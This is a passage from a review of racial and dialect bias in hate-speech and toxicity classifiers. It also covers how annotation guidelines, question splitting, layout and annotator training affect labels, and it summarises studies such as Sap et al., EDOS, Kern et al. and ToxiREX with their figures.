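The AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Correlations were weaker for the more serious labels, at 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta data and −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson data.

Sap and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. The table shows how often the network gave a tweet a label that the annotators had not given it.

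| Training data | Label given wrongly | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged African American English too often and white-aligned English too rarely. The one trained on the Founta data missed almost a third of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, classifying them as normal.

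The often-quoted figure of 46.3% is based on very few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in this test set as toxic, leaving only 49 that were not. With so few tweets, the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 60%. When Xia and colleagues rebuilt the classifier, they got 38.3%. Even a rate of 32% would be more than three times the rate for white-aligned tweets.

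The same classifiers also scored new tweets differently depending on the dialect or the author's race. On average, the one trained on the Davidson data gave AAE tweets a 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by authors who had stated their race, the averages were 20% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The gap is smaller in this second comparison, which doesn't depend on estimated dialect.

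Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained simpler classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose language was mostly AAE or mostly white-aligned. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned users' tweets, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio was 2.2 for "abusive" with the Founta data and 1.4 for "harassment" with a dataset labelled by researchers. It was 2.0 for "sexism" with a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists, so the annotators' commitment to fighting racism did not prevent the gap.

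These comparisons show bias only if tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues state this assumption, and nobody had reliable labels to test it.

### Keyword sampling and swear words

Annotators may have misjudged AAE tweets, but two other explanations don't depend on annotator error. One is how dataset makers chose the tweets. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that searching for likely toxic posts can create false links between wording and toxicity. The Davidson data came from a search for Hatebase terms, some of which are common in everyday AAE. An AAE tweet containing such a term could enter the dataset, while the same user's harmless tweets without one stayed out.

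Other Hatebase terms, such as "bird" and "yankees", have harmless everyday meanings and brought in tweets that annotators rightly labelled "neither". If most of those tweets were white-aligned, AAE would correlate with "offensive" even with every label correct. A classifier would learn the link easily. On the test tweets, a program that labelled all AAE toxic would have been right 97% of the time.

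The correlation between AAE and Perspective's toxicity scores seems to depend a good deal on the choice of tweets. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but only 0.06 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because toxic tweets are rare in ordinary traffic, which limits how strong a correlation can be.

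The other explanation is that the two groups of users really do use certain words at different rates. Davidson and colleagues found a reclaimed form of the n-word in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned users' tweets. When they compared only tweets containing this word, the classifier labelled the AAE users' tweets offensive 1.2 times as often as the others, down from 2.7 times for all tweets, and labelled them hate speech slightly less often than the others. But among tweets containing the b-word, the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled the AAE users' tweets hateful 2.7 times as often as the others, up from 1.8 times for all tweets.

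To test whether single words explained the original correlations, Sap and colleagues recalculated them repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the link between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the reclaimed n-word. Several swear words together could still account for much of the other correlations.

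*Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy et al., 2022) tested this by replacing the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words. A classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 96% of the original tweets offensive and 64% of the edited ones. With the Founta data, the share labelled abusive or hateful fell from 96% to 57%.

Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues looked for four groups of AAE grammatical features, such as habitual "be" and double negatives. The classifier called tweets with these features offensive 25% to 29% of the time, compared with 28% for all the AAE tweets in the study. But every tweet was in AAE, so the comparison can't show how the classifier would treat the same sentence in standard grammar.

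The edited tweets still got far more "offensive" labels than AAE tweets in general, perhaps partly because the replacement was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in 78%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and broadly confirmed the effect of swear words, but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements. Swearing may not explain all of the bias, though. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools and found that most remained biased against AAE expressions after controls for grammar, word type and meaning.

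Whether a harmless swear word makes a tweet "offensive" depends on the definition. The "offensive" category in the Davidson dataset was meant for tweets that contain offensive terms but attack nobody, so an annotator who put a tweet with "his ass" there arguably followed the instructions. If so, the bias lies in the category, which counts words as offensive even when the people who use them do not find them offensive.

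### Telling annotators about the dialect

To find out whether annotators also misread AAE, Sap and colleagues had workers label the same 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta data under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with the likely race of its author. Each tweet received five labels per condition. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

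| AAE tweets | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone, mean | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone, "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you, mean | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Offensive to you, "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both prompts significantly reduced ratings of how offensive the tweets were to "anyone", but only the race prompt significantly reduced ratings of how offensive they were to "you". Keyword sampling and swearing can't explain the drop, because all three groups rated the same tweets. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) therefore take the experiment as evidence that annotation is part of the problem.

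The experiment does not show that knowing the dialect was enough to change workers' judgements, because both prompts also told them that certain words, including the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may simply have applied this rule, so the experiment tests better instructions as much as background knowledge.

Sap and colleagues also mention the possibility that workers didn't want to seem prejudiced. A worker who learns that a tweet's author is probably Black may rate the tweet as less offensive for that reason, without understanding it any better. This would fit the larger effect of the race prompt on workers' own reactions. An experiment could separate the two causes by telling workers that "his ass" means "him" without saying anything about the author.

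The groups were also small. The race condition had only 81 workers, who each gave about 83 labels on average, so a few unusually lenient people could have lowered the result. The published effects cover AAE tweets only, so it is unknown whether the prompts also made workers more lenient about white-aligned tweets.

About three quarters of the workers were white, and many may not have known AAE well. In later research on annotators' attitudes, higher toxicity ratings for AAE were weakly linked to racist beliefs but not significantly linked to race, so fluency may matter more than race. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in AAE labelled the emotions in tweets from Los Angeles. Their anger labels were less closely tied to swear words than other annotators' labels were. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, labelled 60% of the non-angry AAE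 tweets as angry, compared with 25% for general American English. Anger is different from toxicity, but people who mistake casual swearing for anger will probably also mistake it for abuse.

### Correcting the model or the labels

New labels are expensive, so researchers first tried to remove the bias during training. Xia and colleagues used an adversarial method. Their program turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and one part of the program predicts toxicity from that list. A second part, the adversary, predicts the dialect from the same list. Training favours lists that help to predict toxicity but leave the adversary no better than chance at predicting the dialect.

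With the Founta data, the share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell only from 20.9% to 17.7%. With the Davidson data, the comparable figure rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, a difference of about two tweets in a small test set. Longer training removed more of the dialect information, but the classifier's accuracy then dropped sharply.

However, the method treats the labels as correct. If annotators labelled harmless AAE tweets abusive, knowing the dialect helps to predict their labels. A classifier that ignores dialect will then look less accurate on test data with the same bias.

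In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared such corrections with changing the labels. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the Founta data. To measure racial bias, they counted how often it flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
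|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training that discounts dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on the hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling some AAE tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. A model trained on the hardest tweets wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets, but the gap was almost unchanged, at 5.3 points. Another way of selecting training tweets cut the gap to 4.3 points but did not reduce the errors on AAE tweets.

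To relabel the tweets, the researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three researchers checked a sample of 50 and, on average, agreed with 84% of the changes.

The comparison favours relabelling somewhat, because labels could change only from toxic to harmless, so almost any classifier trained on the new labels would flag fewer AAE tweets and miss some that should be flagged. Overall F1 on the original test labels fell only from 0.923 to 0.916, but those labels may contain the same bias. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE.

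Changing the model can still help. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) report that combining classifiers, including one specialised for AAE, substantially reduced racial bias with little loss of performance.

### Dialect bias in current systems

Language models have replaced many of these classifiers, but they still tend to rate AAE more harshly. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated AAE texts as more toxic than texts in standard American English, though the average difference was only 0.09 points. All 19 models rated AAE texts as less professional, by an average of 0.77 points.

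Older toxicity filters may have contributed to this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters for toxic or low-quality text disproportionately remove AAE from language models' training data, and that AAE makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The paper also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often scored white mainstream English higher.

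Systems do especially badly with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, most of them from 2024, on posts that community members had labelled. For the n-word, the best system reached a kappa of 0.04 with the majority label, and nearly all the others scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The annotators themselves agreed little about these posts, so even a good system could not have scored very high.

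In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the same content in several dialects instead of comparing different posts. They had a language model translate 4,616 prompts for image generators from standard American English into AAE and four other varieties of English. A small open-source filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English.

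OpenAI's moderation service erred in the opposite direction, catching 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English and 26.9% of those in AAE. A system can therefore fail AAE speakers by missing harmful text as well as by flagging harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues point out that reducing false alarms by making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

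Machine translation is a weakness of this experiment because it can add words that filters react to. In one example, it changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell". Kim and colleagues did check the translations by converting them back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. They also added random typos to the standard English prompts until a language model's representation of the text had changed as much as it did with dialect. The typos did not have the same effect on the filters, so the filters were reacting to more than unfamiliar spelling.

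When the researchers retrained the open-source filter on equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared. They had given each translated prompt the same label as the original, so no annotator's view of AAE could affect the training data. Balancing the dialects in the Davidson or Founta data would not remove the gap, because the biased labels would remain.

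## How guidelines and question design shape labels

Dataset makers can change their instructions more easily than their annotators' beliefs. Sap and colleagues lowered offensiveness ratings of the same African American English tweets by adding a few sentences about the dialect to the instructions. But before writing instructions, dataset makers have to decide whether they want annotators' own opinions or the consistent application of a rule.

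### Opinions or rulings

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name two approaches, descriptive and prescriptive annotation, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. In the prescriptive approach, they apply one written standard, even if they disagree with it. Researchers studying how people differ over hate speech need descriptive labels, while a platform training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

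Disagreement between annotators is part of the result in a descriptive dataset, although a careless click looks the same as an unusual opinion. In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement is a fault to correct, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear.

The two approaches also require different resources. A descriptive dataset needs many annotators per post, drawn from the population whose views it is meant to represent. If 30% of a population find a post hateful, there is a 34% chance that none of three randomly chosen members will say so. A prescriptive dataset can use fewer annotators, but someone has to write rules that cover the posts, and annotators need time to learn them.

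Bhandari gives the example of a team collecting posts about sexual minorities. To build a moderation system, the team would write precise rules based on local law and add examples with agreed labels. To study opinions, it would just ask annotators whether they consider each post hateful towards sexual minorities. The team could not later use those opinions to train a system meant to find only explicit hate, because some annotators would have counted implicit hate too.

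Many datasets fall between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues assessed 11 datasets and found that neither approach fit two of the most used, Waseem and Hovy's and Davidson and colleagues'. One of Waseem and Hovy's criteria is whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion, and Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech depends on the writer's apparent intent.

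If two of three annotators in the Davidson data labelled a tweet hate speech, the third may have a different view of hate speech or may have misapplied the definition. The labels may reflect the definition or the annotators' own views, so a sociologist can't treat them as opinions, and a platform can't treat the majority label as a ruling on whether the tweet meets the definition.

### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

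Adding a definition to the question does not make annotation prescriptive in practice. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. A randomly chosen group of 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. The definition covered promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

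| | Definition shown | No definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets people would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups and all three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The two groups also largely agreed on which tweets were worst. Across the 20 tweets, the share of one group that answered "hate speech" had a correlation of 0.895 with the share of the other.

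Seeing the definition made people more willing to ban tweets, but the difference in hate speech labels was not statistically significant. Participants who saw it were asked whether each tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned, and their answers to the two questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly adjusted their own opinion to the definition. Participants may instead have been reporting what Twitter's rules required, since the definition was a list of things users may not post.

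Röttger and colleagues also tested detailed guidelines. They divided 60 British workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
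| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The published figures imply that chance would have produced 67–71% agreement in every group. The higher kappa therefore reflects more agreement between annotators, not a change in how common the label "hateful" was.

In both experiments, people given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their opinion. The definition Röttger and colleagues used calls a post hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. Annotators must still decide what is abusive, which is much of the original question. The two groups in that experiment also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so the group given the definition was probably still using its own judgement.

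The detailed guidelines may not be the only reason for the rise to 0.78. The researchers wanted objective judgements, so they also told workers in that group to disregard their own feelings. The short-definition prompt printed in the paper doesn't include this instruction. A fourth group, given the short definition and the same instruction, would have shown how much the instruction contributed.

Dataset makers can't use either experiment to estimate how much agreement to expect. Ross and colleagues used only 20 tweets on one subject. Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one, to encourage disagreement. An ordinary dataset has more clear-cut posts, which people mostly agree about anyway, so guidelines would probably raise agreement less. Both teams also measured only whether workers agreed with one another, and workers who skimmed the guidelines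 and took the same shortcut would also get a high kappa.

### The parts of a good guideline

The published guidelines for EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 comments labelled for sexism, take the prescriptive approach. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (*SemEval-2023 Task 10*, 2023) took half the comments from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a home for free speech, including far-right speech.

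A guideline first has to set its scope. EDOS defines sexist content as any abuse of women, implicit or explicit, that is based on their gender alone or combined with another characteristic, as in abuse of Muslim women. The definition leaves out the writer's motive and the effect on the reader, which are both hard to judge. Racism and antisemitism are out of scope, but annotators could flag such comments as having another target. A majority did so for 2,098 of the 15,146 comments labelled "not sexist". Without the flag, a researcher might have thought these comments were harmless.

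EDOS annotators first decided whether a comment was sexist, then which of four categories it belonged to, and finally which of 11 more specific descriptions fitted it. The table shows where four examples from the guidelines belong.

| Comment | Category | Specific description |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate women" | derogation | aggressive or emotive attack |
| "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" | animosity | backhanded compliment |
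| "Stop being such a little b\*\*\*\*" | animosity | casual use of a gendered slur |
| "Men and women's brains are wired different bro" | animosity | fixed gender differences or stereotypes |

Without guidelines, annotators would probably disagree about the last three. The guidelines count all of them as sexist, including a slur that the writer did not use to attack women. Of the 4,854 sexist comments, 910 (19%) are specifically labeled as casual use of a slur. Because EDOS labels these comments separately, a researcher who disagrees with counting them as sexist can remove them.

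Guidelines also need exceptions for posts that mention abuse without being abusive. *SWSR* (2021), which describes a Chinese dataset on sexism, lists six kinds of sexist comment and excludes neutral descriptions and testimonies, so a woman's account of being harassed is not labelled sexist. However, one of the six kinds is abuse of people who attack a gender group or have a negative attitude to it. Taken literally, this would count an angry insult to a sexist as sexism, whereas Parent and colleagues exclude counter-speech from abuse.

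Borderline examples show annotators how a rule applies when a post seems to fit two labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used a tutorial that included the tweet about a football team's racist name, which annotators in the Davidson data had mislabelled as hate speech. They told annotators to label it offensive but not hateful, because the writer opposes racism. Examples can also narrow what annotators notice. Bhandari cites a 2023 study by Parmar and others in which crowd workers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, and models trained on the resulting labels did not generalise beyond those patterns.

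Annotators need a way to handle posts that remain unclear. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, provided an "unclassifiable" label, which 6.4% of their English and Danish comments received. Caselli and colleagues counted unclear posts as "not abusive". In EDOS, experts decided whenever the three annotators were not unanimous about whether a comment was sexist.

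Finally, guidelines need revision after a trial, because their writers can't foresee every kind of post. Kirk and colleagues drafted their categories from earlier research, adjusted them to real comments and took annotators' feedback into account during two months of labelling. Dencker and colleagues revised their guidelines over the first 200 tweets. When guidelines change late, earlier labels follow an older rule, so dataset makers have to relabel the affected posts or record which version each label follows.

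Even guidelines with most of these parts may not produce high agreement. Dencker's trained annotators reached an alpha of only 0.46 for hate in English and 0.58 in Danish. The wording of the guidelines may be partly to blame. They define hate by the writer's motivation, and they call demeaning language "typically" hateful and slurs "often" a sign of hate, so annotators have to decide when the exceptions apply.

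Crowd workers did far worse with the EDOS guidelines. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) gave 43 workers the relevant parts of the guidelines for EDOS and for a dataset on misogyny. The workers relabelled 1,600 posts from the two datasets, with up to 23 labels per post. Their agreement was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.02). Their majority labels matched the original ones on 70.8% of posts, but 78% of the original labels were negative, so labelling every post negative would have matched more often.

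These workers came from the same platform and country as those in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where kappa reached 0.78. Subtle sexism is probably harder to recognise than hate speech, and EDOS has more categories to learn. But such a low alpha also suggests that many workers hardly used the guidelines they were given.

### Splitting the judgement into smaller questions

Another way to reduce personal judgement is to stop asking annotators whether a post is hate speech. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, designed such a scheme for MaNeCo, a collection of comments from a Maltese newspaper. Annotators answer these questions:

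1. Is the attitude in the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, is the target an individual or a group? If it is an individual, is the reason their membership of a group?
3. How does the writer express the attitude: with a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat?
4. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

The researchers then label a comment as hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority and contains a suggestion or a threat. The sentence "the refugees will live off our money" would be a negative generalisation about a minority, but not hate speech, because it contains no suggestion or threat. A researcher who prefers a broader definition could include such generalisations without asking anyone to label the comments again.

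In a trial with 15 comments, 12 people used the definition of hate speech in Maltese criminal law and another 12 used the split questions. Average agreement was 76.8% with the legal definition and 84.6% with the labels derived from the split questions. Both kappas reported in the paper were also higher with the split questions. Fleiss' kappa is given as 0.54 for the legal definition and 0.69 for the split questions, and Randolph's kappa as 0.48 and 0.58. The two measures seem to be swapped, because Randolph's kappa assumes 50% chance agreement when there are two labels, which turns the percentages into 0.54 and 0.69.

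Part of the improvement may come from converting the answers into labels. If one annotator sees an insult and another a stereotype, they disagree about the comment, but both answers become "not hate speech". Participants agreed much less about how writers expressed an attitude than about the attitude itself or its target. The questions also did not remove personal opinion. Some participants admitted feeling tempted to call a comment negative when they disagreed with it.

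*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) takes the idea further. Three annotators per language labelled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with the preceding conversation in view. They first decided whether a comment might be toxic and whether it was a reasoned reply to the previous one. They went no further if it was neither, or if its only problem was inappropriate words. Otherwise they wrote down the main toxic implication and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned, whether it described those people's situation, character or behaviour, and whether the writer seemed to believe or desire it.

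Researchers can combine these answers to match different definitions. For example, *ToxiREX* translates one existing scheme's threat category as an intention to put a person or group in a bad situation in the future. Researchers could use the same answers for a dataset that defines threats more narrowly.

Annotators did not agree more easily on the smaller questions. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic, 0.36 for whom the implication concerned, 0.24 for what kind of thing it described and 0.03 for whether it was a stereotype. The last three figures are also uncertain because they cover only the 19 to 62 comments per language in which all three annotators found a toxic implication.

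Much of this disagreement arose because annotators chose different implications of the same comment. For example, three annotators gave different answers that all fit a comment connecting the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with the president's religious politics. One recorded that Turkish Muslims had come to harm, while the other two recorded bad behaviour by the president or his government.

To find out how common this was, the English annotators reviewed 47 comments. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. However, they were judging their own disagreements, and the review covered only comments where they had agreed on the first four questions.

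Splitting a labelling question into smaller ones helps most when all annotators answer about the same thing. The MaNeCo questions are about the whole comment, whereas *ToxiREX* lets each annotator choose an implication. The *ToxiREX* answers contain more information about a comment but are harder to merge into one label.

### Recording the rule behind a label

Two annotators may give the same label for different reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guideline-centred method that records those reasons. Annotators see a list of rules but not the labels, and choose the rules that apply to each text. The researchers decide separately which label each rule leads to, then convert the annotators' choices into labels.

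Under the EDOS guidelines, an annotator would label the comment about delicate flowers a "backhanded compliment". One researcher could convert that label to "sexist", another to "animosity", and a third, who wants to find only open hostility, to "not hostile". If researchers later change their minds about backhanded compliments, they need to change only the conversion.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a different task, judging whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two people labelled 200 sentences in the usual way, and two others chose from 12 rules. Agreement on the final labels was similar across two batches, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.62 for the usual method and 0.46 and 0.58 for the new one. Agreement on the choice of rules was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39.

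The pair who recorded rules chose different ones for 115 of the 200 sentences, but still gave the same label to 66 of those 115. They agreed on the label for 151 sentences in total, so they had chosen different rules for 44% of the sentences they agreed on. Someone who saw only the labels would have overestimated how similarly the two annotators read the guidelines. The pair who used the usual method reported that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences, but no one can tell from their labels when they did.

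The method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the other method. It may also work less well for toxic speech, because an annotator who chooses a rule about threats or slurs can easily guess that it leads to "toxic", even when the labels are hidden. Only two people used each method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other annotators would perform.

The recorded rules also let researchers check what a classifier has learned. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a language model to match EDOS comments with the guidelines' specific descriptions. The model recognised 788 of the 970 sexist comments in the test set. An ordinary test would have counted all 788 as correct, but the model matched 423 of them with the wrong description.

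### When the layout changes and the guidelines do not

Labels also depend on how the questions appear on the screen. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to label 3,000 tweets from the Davidson data. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. All five used the same definitions and examples, and each tweet received three labels per layout.

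| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

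The highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter above the lowest. Showing both labels on a single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators could tick both labels, but some may have stopped after one. Seeing the labels together may also have led annotators to exaggerate the difference between them.

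In the last two layouts, annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then saw the same tweets again for the other question. They applied each label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired or bored by then, but did not test this. Annotators may also have found the tweets less shocking the second time.

The size and direction of such effects are hard to predict. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Beck and others in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the newer experiment, reversing the question order on paired screens made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. The single screen produced the most "offensive" labels in 2022 and the fewest in 2023. Dataset makers therefore can't correct for a layout by adding or subtracting a fixed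 amount.

The majority labels for hate speech also differed between layouts, with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for each pair. But two panels of three people would often disagree even with the same layout, and the experiment did not compare panels that used the same one. The overall rates are therefore better evidence of a layout effect than the disagreements over individual tweets.

To see whether the differences in labels affected models, Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT separately on the labels from each layout. They tested all five versions on the combined labels from every layout, using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels. It ranged from 0.772 (with single-screen labels) to 0.802 for offensive language, and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The models trained on hate speech labels from the last layout also needed more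 data to perform acceptably.

These effects are modest, and a model did no better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from others. The models also agreed with one another about hate speech (alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) more than the panels had, probably because training on thousands of labels averaged out some of the inconsistency between small panels. Models still scored lower on offensive language when the test labels came from the single-screen layout. A researcher who uses one layout for both training and testing would not notice this difference.

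The order in which annotators see posts can also affect their labels. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three crowdsourced datasets that an annotator's label for an item was related to the labels they had given just before. Some annotators may avoid repeating a label, and others may judge a mild post more leniently after a severe one. Showing each annotator the posts in a different random order keeps a post from always following the same one, though it doesn't prevent these effects.

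Wording can affect labels more than layout does. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the 31 people who saw no definition called 40.3% of tweets hate speech but would have banned only 17.6%. If a dataset maker had labeled hate speech by asking whether to ban each tweet, fewer than half as many labels would have been positive.

Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best. They recommend using several in one project, which lets the errors of one layout partly offset those of another. For a descriptive dataset, publishing the exact questions and screens is just as important, because readers can't interpret an opinion without knowing what the annotators were asked.

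### Agreement on an unfair standard

Guidelines can get annotators to apply the same standard, but high agreement is not evidence that the standard is fair. A rule that any tweet containing a slur is hate speech would be easy to follow and would probably produce a very high kappa. It would also require annotators to label every reclaimed use as hateful, even when they recognised it as reclaimed, and this would mostly harm the groups that the slurs target.

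Prescriptive annotation moves some of the power to decide from annotators to the people who write the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn that these writers may disregard minority views if they don't involve marginalised people. They recommend a diverse group of annotators to address remaining bias, even when everyone has to follow the same rules. Diverse annotators can point out a bad rule during a trial, but once the rules are final, annotators can only apply them.

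Outsiders can examine and dispute written rules, such as the EDOS rule that casual use of gendered slurs counts as sexist, but not the private standards of crowd workers. This is only possible if dataset makers publish their guidelines, and platforms often don't publish theirs. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower had to leak the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021.

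Even long guidelines don't cover every post. Where they give no answer, annotators have to use their own judgement, and their beliefs can influence the label again. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often this happens, assuming that annotators always agreed on posts the detailed guidelines settled and agreed on the rest 72.5% of the time, the same rate as the group with the short definition. The overall agreement of 93.7% would then mean that the guidelines settled about 77% of the posts and left 23% to personal judgement.

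Those remaining posts will tend to be ironic, coded or otherwise implicit, and judging them takes background knowledge that members of the target group are more likely to have. A dataset can thus have high overall agreement but unreliable labels for subtle abuse aimed at a particular group. Calculating agreement separately for each target group and each rule would reveal this.

It is also unclear how much detailed guidelines weaken the link between beliefs and labels. Röttger and colleagues recorded their annotators' gender but not their politics or attitudes. Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes, which predicted labels even though workers had the guidelines. Workers who scored high on hostility to feminism, or on support for some groups dominating others, labelled fewer posts sexist than those with moderate scores. Workers with high authoritarianism scores labelled more posts sexist,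 though those with very high scores did not differ significantly from the moderate group.

The low alpha in that study suggests that many workers hardly applied the guidelines, so the study can't show what would happen if they had. A better test would measure the attitudes of annotators who demonstrably follow the guidelines, and compare their labels with those of similar people asked only for their opinion. If attitudes predicted the labels in the second group but not in the first, the guidelines would have reduced annotator bias as well as disagreement.

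## What choosing and training annotators can fix

Written rules help only if annotators learn and apply them, and many of the crowd workers given the EDOS guidelines apparently did not. Some dataset makers instead hire a small team, teach it the guidelines and supervise it for weeks or months.

### How a trained team works

The first step is to screen annotators. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) hired 36 people to label 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. For each of eight languages, they looked for native or near-native speakers who had annotated before and knew how people talk locally. Where a language has several dialects, they tried to recruit from more than one.

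New annotators study the guidelines and label practice posts, and a trainer goes through their mistakes with them. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe four weeks of this training for the Contextual Abuse Dataset, which they built from Reddit conversations. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained six undergraduates in three rounds.

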